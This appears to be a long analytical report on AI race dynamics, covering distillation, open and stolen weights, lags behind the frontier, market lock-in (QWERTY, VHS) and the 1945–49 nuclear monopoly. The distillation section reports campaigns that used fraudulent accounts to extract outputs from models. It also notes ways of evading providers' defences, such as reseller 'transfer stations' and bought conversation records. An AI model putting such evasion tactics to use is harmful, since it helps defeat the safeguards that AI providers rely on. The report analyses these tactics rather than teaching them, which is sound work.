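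Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. At the moment these moves probably favour the leader. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers but that the United States attracts the most talented. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. High pay helps to keep researchers from taking their knowledge to followers, but a government that made foreign researchers unwelcome would lead some of them to leave.

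Once one developer shows that a result is possible, followers know where to spend their effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had done it. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that some Chinese companies started building large models only after DeepSeek's success and needed about six months to get near the best open-weight models. They also had DeepSeek's papers and models to work from, so knowing that the result was possible doesn't fully explain their speed. A company can withhold that knowledge only by keeping the result itself secret, which it can't do while selling it.

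Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

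### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a follower sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This passes on skills visible in the answers, but not the leader's parameters, data or training methods. Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have distilled R1 using about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

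DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one science test (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

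Smaller models keep less of R1's ability. Epoch AI estimates from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A follower also has to train its model by trial and error, because imitating answers isn't enough for a model to learn to reason across many kinds of task.

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, adds a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22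 April and 5 June 2026. These counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

The most prominent case of 2026 concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot six days later of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

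Some distillation from Fable seems likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. But Fable 5 came out in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks with it. That was hardly enough time to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though it was enough to improve one that was nearly finished. Moonshot may have gained more from older Claude models, which the agencies also accuse it of distilling.

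The agencies' account isn't reliable in every detail. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data taken between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Distillers can avoid some of these measures by using "transfer stations", resellers that hide who is asking. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to stop than direct attacks. The surest defence is to keep the best model in-house or sell it only to trusted customers, but the company then loses income that would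 help pay for the next one.

### Open weights and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), everyone gets the model's full ability at once, but not necessarily the data and methods needed to build its successor. The leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so published weights mostly let other followers catch up with the best open developer.

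A developer can keep the weights of future models private, but it can't take back those it has released. Baidu began releasing open-weight models after R1's success, while Alibaba and Meta have moved towards closed ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the American government defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation in the same week that it accused Moonshot.

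Espionage could also give a follower the leader's closed weights. China-US Focus distinguishes this from distillation, because a thief copies the parameters and gets everything the model can do. The theft would eliminate the lead that came from that model, provided the thief had enough chips to run it. Spies could also take plans, code and experimental results, which would help with later models. A company can limit who has access and defend its networks, but nobody knows how well this works, since a victim may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it.

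### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months from January to late May 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

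This method favours followers. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older rival if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the statistical resamples. If Epoch AI instead required its estimated score to be higher than the rival's, the lag would be six months.

Government testers have found longer lags on some measures. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI, its British counterpart, found that in June the best open-weight model for cyberattacks trailed by four to seven months. Earlier models had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent results, one for cyberattacks and one for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. The table also includes Raschka's measurement of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

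| Measured by | What they tested | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Cyberattacks | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

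Kimi K3 made the gap between American and Chinese AI look smaller. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports that after K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163.

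But the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed unevenly, widening when leaders jump ahead and shrinking as followers work out how they did it. By SCSP's approximate reading of the same index, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then rose to 9 by November 2025.

K3 was also much weaker at some tasks than at others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

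The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these results fit the accusation of distillation. This is plausible because Anthropic's safeguards block most of Fable's answers about cyberattacks, so a distiller could not collect many. Moonshot may also have trained K3 less on cyberattacks.

The lead has also changed among the American companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro edged past OpenAI's best model in February 2026, OpenAI retook the lead in March, and Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook both in June. The February and March margins were about a point, well within the index's uncertainty. A runaway lead would require one company to stay ahead for much longer than this.

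### Why public scores can mislead

The gap between the leading companies and their followers is probably larger than public comparisons suggest. Testers can compare only the models they have access to, and the leaders do not always release their strongest ones. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find this year's weaknesses in cryptography. Followers may hold models back too, but those that publish their best models soon after finishing them have less unreleased work.

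Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A company's choice of tests matters as well. On the 35 results that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

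Tests stop being informative when most models do well on them. In the distillation table, the medium-sized model is less than 5 percentage points behind R1 on MATH, where R1's score is nearly perfect, but 24 points behind on AIME. Someone who saw only the MATH results would think the two models were nearly equal.

Lags measured in months can also mislead. In June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But the leader, Fable 5, was already at 60, and the 3.4 months don't measure how long GLM-5.2 would take to match it. If progress speeds up, a follower can also fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same.

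### Computing power and export controls

By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much computing power in AI clusters as China in May 2025. The differences between companies can be larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates, as quoted by PodRocket, that Google has about 25 per cent of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11 per cent each, and Anthropic 6 per cent, and that each has far more than any Chinese developer.

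The United States tries to preserve this advantage with export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It has relaxed them to let approved Chinese customers buy a more powerful chip than before, but it still restricted Nvidia's Blackwell generation in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers in Thailand. Chinese companies can also rent chips from cloud providers abroad.

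Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. Lambert, who has spoken to most of the leading ones, thinks they have no immediate way to train on the scale of the big American companies. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown somewhat, while the gap in ability has stayed about the same.

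Export controls could also backfire by pushing China towards self-sufficiency. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, and DW describes Chinese companies turning to open models built on "good enough" technology. But neither gives China the ability to make advanced chips. Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chip production improve over the longer term, but does not expect the gap in AI to narrow much in the next two or three years.

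The evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers is therefore better than the evidence that the controls have made China self-sufficient in chips. But nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and China had other reasons to want its own chip industry. The effect of the controls may grow, since chips will matter more as AI does more of the research.

### Whether leaks would stop

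Catching up may become harder if AI takes over the leader's research. In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argued that leaks would then fall sharply, because no humans would know the important secrets and there would be no human spies among the researchers. He also argued that it would be easier for a company to stop its AIs from leaking than to stop an industry full of people, and that a country with better AI would be better at keeping hackers out.

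Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they account for much of the spread of AI. OpenAI probably revealed more by selling and publicising its reasoning models than it lost to spies.

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for staff leaving for rivals and for espionage. An employee who never understood a discovery can't take it to a rival. K3's poor results against Chrome also make it plausible that a follower's AI would struggle to break into a leader's systems. But some people would still know the leader's secrets as long as it wanted people to direct its AIs and check their work. If nobody knew them, the leader would have very little idea what its AIs were doing.

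The argument applies much less to the other channels. A leader can already stop publishing papers and weights without help from AI. Distillation does not depend on a leak, because competitors train on answers that the leader sells. Competitors would also still learn what is possible from a new product, even if the company kept its internal work secret. To close these last two channels, the leader would have to keep its best systems off the market.

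Kokotajlo expected a leader with superintelligence to use its best AI itself and sell something weaker. Davidson thought this would depend on how much competition the leader faced. If two American companies were equally advanced, each would want to sell its best model before the other did, and foreign customers could use those models to copy American technology. A company with no close rival, especially one that made its own products with its AI, would have good reason not to sell its best model. So followers would lose their easiest way of catching up at about the time one company was well ahead.

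## When markets settle on one winner

A company can match the leader's technology and still fail to win over the leader's customers. People may stay with a product because everyone they deal with uses it, or because changing would cost too much. The economist Brian Arthur showed that such a market could settle on a single winner even if chance decided who got ahead early.

Arthur's explanation depends on increasing returns, which means that a product becomes more attractive or cheaper as more people use it. One source is the network effect, in which each user benefits when other people use the same product, as with telephones. Another is learning, since makers improve a product as they gain experience with it.

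### Arthur's model

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In Puffert's numerical version in *Path Dependence*, a technology is worth 10 to adopters who prefer it and 8 to the rest, plus 0.1 for each previous adopter.

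Suppose that 50 people have chosen A and 40 have chosen B. The next person prefers B. A is worth 8 + 5 = 13 to them and B is worth 10 + 4 = 14, so they choose B. But if 70 people have chosen A and 45 have chosen B, A is worth 15 and B 14.5, so even someone who prefers B will choose A. That choice makes A more attractive, and from then on everybody chooses A. This lock-in happens once either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, the difference in taste (2) divided by the value of one more adopter (0.1).

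Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One technology will eventually be 21 ahead, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average. If it takes exactly that many, the winner will have 231 of them, or 52 per cent, so a market can lock in while it still looks evenly split. Small early leads also matter a good deal. If A is 10 ahead, it has a 74 per cent chance of winning.

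Nobody could predict the winner from people's tastes and the technologies' merits, because these are the same whichever one wins. A small subsidy would not reverse the result. B's supporters would each need a subsidy of slightly more than 2 to choose B again when A leads by 40, and more than 20 when A leads by 220.

The result depends on how strongly returns increase with adoption. If each adopter adds only 0.01, lock-in requires a lead of more than 200 and takes about 40,000 adopters on average. If a technology stops improving after its fifteenth adopter, its users gain at most 1.5 from one another. This is less than the difference in taste, so everyone chooses their favourite, and A and B share the market. Arthur had already noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that two technologies could coexist if the gains from adoption ran out.

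In the model, people also cannot delay their choice, use both technologies or switch later. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to get ahead.

### How a worse technology could win

In the first example neither technology is better overall. Arthur used a second one to show that a market could settle on the worse of the two. Here everyone has the same tastes, but B improves faster than A as people adopt it:

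| People who have already adopted it | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on, so nobody chooses B. If the values change after every ten adopters, a hundred people get a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

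The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that somebody could make money by correcting this mistake. A company that owned B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90, to make B worth as much to them as being the first user of A. After thirty adopters, B would be the better choice without a subsidy, and the company could charge the remaining seventy up to 840 in total. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore expected markets to avoid mistakes that people could foresee and afford to correct, and they knew of no convincing case of a market making one.

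Puffert replies that early in a technology's life people rarely know what the table would look like. Coordination can also fail. British railways kept using very small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian estimates that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The wagons had many owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

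Ownership makes a bad technology less likely to win, but it doesn't make a single winner less likely. A company that believes in lock-in has good reason to sell below cost until it is far enough ahead. This idea became popular in the technology industry. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then of Sun Microsystems, saying that Sun launched its Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

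### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter partly to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with this layout, and new designs were solving the jamming problem in other ways.

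When touch typing appeared, people learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. A rival manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so rivals adopted QWERTY. Most of the industry was moving to it by the mid-1890s.

David also believed that QWERTY was much worse than a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described the Navy's study in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in *Reason*.

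The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their speed rose by 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. But the study measured the gains differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. People improve during their first few tests, so averaging them makes the starting speed look higher and the gain smaller. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to a later researcher, ran the Navy's experiment himself.

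Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are much smaller. Puffert reports a range of 2 to 6 per cent from studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, and about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. So the world has probably lost little by keeping QWERTY, but this doesn't refute David's account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they had no evidence that any did so when it mattered.

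Anyone could make a QWERTY typewriter, and many companies did, so Remington did not get a monopoly. A market can lock in to one technology and still have many sellers.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American home market for nearly two years. Its rival JVC developed VHS, which used a larger cassette with room for more tape. When the American company RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS overtook Betamax within months. By 1984, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

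Arthur explained VHS's win over Betamax by positive feedback from film rental. Shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which led new buyers to choose that format, which led shops to stock even more. He also suggested that the market might have picked the worse system, if Betamax did have better pictures. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that VHS won because buyers wanted longer recordings. They also found no consistent difference in picture quality. In four *Consumer Reports* reviews, VHS came out ahead twice and Betamax once, and the other review found no difference.

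The two explanations are compatible. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that feedback from rental shops helps to explain why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax. However, the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead. Longer recordings, and JVC's decision to share its format with other large manufacturers, seem to have given VHS its lead. Increasing returns then expanded that lead to nearly the whole market. Sony's early start did not protect it, because a rival offered something better before enough people had bought Betamax.

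Markets can also settle on different winners in different places. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that George Stephenson took from an English mining tramway. Builders nearly always matched new lines to the ones they connected to, so regions that had started with another width kept it. Spain still has its own because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. The same could happen with AI if American and Chinese systems each became standard in a group of countries and did not work well together.

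### Leaders that lasted and leaders that fell

Google handled roughly nine in ten of the world's web searches from the early 2010s to the mid-2020s, and Microsoft's Windows has run most desktop computers since the 1990s. Other leaders in computing soon lost their position. Netscape had most of the market for web browsers in the mid-1990s and lost it to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which later lost it to Google's Chrome. Facebook overtook MySpace within a few years.

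Windows benefits from a strong network effect, because developers write programs for the system with the most users, and anyone who leaves may have to replace their programs. But Windows itself replaced an earlier Microsoft system, DOS, which had replaced CP/M. Moving from DOS to Windows was easier than moving to an Apple Macintosh, as Reason points out, because people could keep much of their hardware.

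Almost nothing stops people from switching browsers, since most websites work in any of them and a new one is free to download. Microsoft beat Netscape largely by including Internet Explorer with Windows, so its control of the operating system market helped it win the browser market. Distribution has also helped Google in search. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers.

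MySpace's loss to Facebook is harder for Arthur's theory to explain, since social networks have some of the strongest network effects. But most people only need their friends to be on a network. Facebook started in universities, where it could win over one group of friends at a time, and its members could keep their MySpace accounts while they decided. A network effect protects a leader much less if customers can use two products at once.

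### Whether being first helps

Famous cases like these can be chosen to support either side, so studies of many markets are a better test. In 1988 Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed why being first might help. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology, take scarce assets such as the best suppliers, and gain customers who would find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer cheaply, technology and tastes can change, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it is still earning money from its old product.

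Earlier research had found that pioneers had average market shares of around 30 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted this because the research covered only surviving businesses and often relied on managers to say whether their own company had been a pioneer. In one widely used database, 52 per cent of businesses described themselves as pioneers. A successful company may come to believe it was first once people have forgotten the companies that came before it.

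Golder and Tellis instead searched old magazines and books for the first company to sell each product. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, mostly consumer goods, and calculated their main results from the 36 categories where they could identify the pioneer:

| | First company to sell the product | Market leader when sales began to grow quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
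| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again the leader in 1990 | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out failed firms makes being first look better than it is. Of the 36 pioneers, 19 survived, with an average market share of 19 per cent. The other 17 had failed and had a share of zero, which brings the average for all 36 down to 10 per cent. A study of the survivors alone would nearly double the apparent reward for being first.

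Many of the real pioneers are obscure. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold computers before Apple. The early leaders in the right-hand column entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis think these companies succeeded because they saw an opportunity and spent heavily on it. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) likewise describes how latecomers can overtake a pioneer through innovation, as Gillette did in razors.

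The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers. Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders because they were already leading, so unsurprisingly many did well later. They also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that failed may have made money first. But the choice of categories can't explain the pioneers' poor results, since two of the three samples favoured products with long-lasting leaders or famous pioneers.

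ChatGPT resembles an early leader more than a pioneer. Companies were already selling access to language models when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but ChatGPT made the market grow quickly. In the post-war categories, 44 per cent of early leaders were still ahead in 1990. That is a real advantage, but evidence from products such as shampoo and light beer is weak when applied to a product that may help design its own successor.

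### How well AI fits the conditions

AI developers have large fixed costs. Grogan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, and around $500 million on GPT-4.5 in 2025. A company can spread this cost over all its customers, so a $500 million training run costs $50 per customer with 10 million customers and $5 with 100 million. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, adds that a company can often supply a trained model to millions more people at little extra cost. That extra cost is higher for AI than for ordinary software, because every answer uses computing power, and an agent that works for hours uses a lot of it.

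High fixed costs limit the number of sellers but need not reduce it to one. Suppose customers pay developers a combined $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $15 billion a year, the market can support four. If that cost rises to $40 billion and the market does not grow, the market can support only one. The number falls when the cost of competing grows faster than the market, and price competition would leave room for fewer developers than this division suggests. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading developers but warns that economies of scale could concentrate the market in future.

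Learning from use could give the leader a more lasting advantage. Zeytoon-Nejad argues that more data and more use often improve AI systems, which would give the company with the most customers the best product. Grogan is more doubtful, because developers train models mostly on public text that rivals can also collect, so any advantage in data has to come from work with particular customers. Neither shows how much a developer gains from an extra million users. Some of what a developer learns from its users will also reach its competitors through distillation.

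Network effects look weak so far. In an interview published as Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman contrasts AI with social networking. Someone whose friends were on Facebook needed to be there too, but a person can use Claude well even when everyone else uses ChatGPT. Network effects could still develop if, for example, agents from the same company worked together better than agents from different ones.

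Furman also thinks that switching between the two is relatively easy so far. This is an observation rather than a measurement, and it may not apply to a company that has built its procedures around one model. New typewriter manufacturers could win over typists by copying the keyboard layout they had already learned. Similarly, if an AI company's customers mainly learn how to give instructions, a rival can accept the same instructions. Years of stored conversations, or an agent's knowledge of how a particular office works, would be much harder to copy, so customers who rely on them might find it difficult to switch.

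Customers can also use several suppliers at once, which violates one of the main assumptions in Arthur's model. A software company can send difficult problems to an expensive AI model and routine ones to a cheap one, then change that arrangement the next month. The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI shows that even a very large customer can change suppliers, though not immediately.

Control of chips and distribution is probably the strongest reason to expect concentration. Grogan describes two groups, OpenAI backed by Microsoft and Anthropic backed by Amazon and Google. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys computing power and chips from Amazon in return. A new developer without such a partner would struggle to get enough computing power. But these ties also help keep several developers in business, because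 each cloud company wants a strong model to attract customers. Google makes its own models and chips and can put its AI into its search engine and phones, much as Microsoft put a browser into Windows.

On balance, these conditions make a few large sellers more likely than a single winner. Furman considers it "far from certain" that the winner will take most of the market, even though investors value AI companies as if it will. A single winner could become more likely if agents became hard to replace or if only one company could afford the next generation of models.

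### Market power and control over a society

A company with a monopoly on the best model could charge only for the difference between that model and the next best. Suppose the best model is worth $100 a month to a customer, and a slightly older open-weight model is worth $90 and costs $5 to run. The customer gains $85 from the older model, so the monopolist can charge at most $15. If the older model were worth only $40, the monopolist could charge $65. A wider gap in capability would therefore give the leader much more money to spend on the next model, even if it already had every customer.

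Furman expects the gap to matter less and less to most customers. He compares AI developers to companies that build ever faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but almost everyone else would be happy with 100. On this view, the best models would compete for a shrinking part of the market, and cheaper ones would be good enough for everyone else. The comparison works less well if companies can turn extra capability directly into profit, for instance by having AI do research that weaker models can't.

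A company with a complete monopoly would still answer to a government. The Bell telephone company and its successor AT&T dominated American telephones for most of a century, but the government regulated them and broke up AT&T in 1984. AI could give its supplier more influence than a telephone network does, because officials may let the AI make decisions as well as carry messages.

Market share can also fail to reflect the more dangerous kinds of power. Furman thinks having the best AI matters in cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best may not work at all. A company with a small share of AI sales could therefore give its government a decisive tool for breaking into other countries' networks, even if the company that sells most of the world's chatbots has nothing comparable.

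## What past technological leads did for states

A lead in technology gives a state power over others only if the state can use that lead before it fades. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats this period as a rough precedent for a decisive strategic advantage. But the United States did not come to rule the world, and the reasons are relevant to how much power a lead in AI might give.

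### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. For most of the time in between, the Americans had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives one count, and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives a higher one:

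| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The lower count comes from the government's own records and is probably more accurate. By that count, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949, more than twice as many as in all previous years combined.

Delivering the bombs would also have been hard. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 the air force had only 22 bombers that could carry them. Under Broiler, a war plan from that year, it would have dropped 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities and repeated the attack if necessary. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, about twice as many as existed in June 1948. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions. Many crews might not have found their targets, because the United States had no spies inside the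 Soviet Union and relied heavily on interviews with German and Japanese veterans.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. The Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions against fewer than 20 American and European ones, although many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength.

Some people wanted the United States to exploit its monopoly anyway. Bostrom names the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Perkins (1994) distinguishes people who called for war outright from those who called for it only if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy, and places Russell in the second group. But Russell did not expect the threat to work. "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", he wrote in May 1948, in a letter quoted in the Russell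 Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, and he thought such a war would be worthwhile despite the harm it would do. Threatening war while expecting the threat to fail is very close to proposing war. According to The Spectator (1996), when the BBC asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

Others besides Russell considered preventive war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work H-Diplo reviews, argues that the impulse towards it was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe.

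The American government offered to share control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations, proposed that an international agency take charge of uranium, thorium and nuclear technology, and that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, notes that Baruch had altered an earlier American plan, partly by insisting that the United States would not destroy its bombs immediately. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was among those who thought the changes would make the plan fail. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. He would also have had to give up his own bomb project first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

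President Truman also had no wish to use the bomb again. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his military chiefs asked him to transfer the bombs from a civilian commission to the armed forces. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) quotes his reply: "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He refused the request two days later. That September, however, he told military leaders that he would use the bomb if it became necessary. The monopoly may have helped discourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but it did not prevent the blockade.

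Soviet spies shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended in 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the design of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly by two or three years.

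The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in this period, but Bostrom's other suggestion, that it could have gained one, is more plausible. Truman held the military budget to about $15 billion a year. After the Soviet test he let it rise, and it reached $48 billion in 1953. By 1955 the country had 2,422 nuclear weapons, with nearly 700 times the explosive power of the 1949 arsenal. A build-up on that scale in 1946 might have made Russell's threat credible, though better bomb designs and new factories would still have taken time. By the time the United States had that many weapons, the Soviet Union could retaliate, at least against American allies in Europe. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every later American advance, so the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority.

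### How long other leads lasted

Bostrom compares the atomic bomb with five other technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, including the ICBM, a missile that can reach another continent, and the MIRV, a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
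| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

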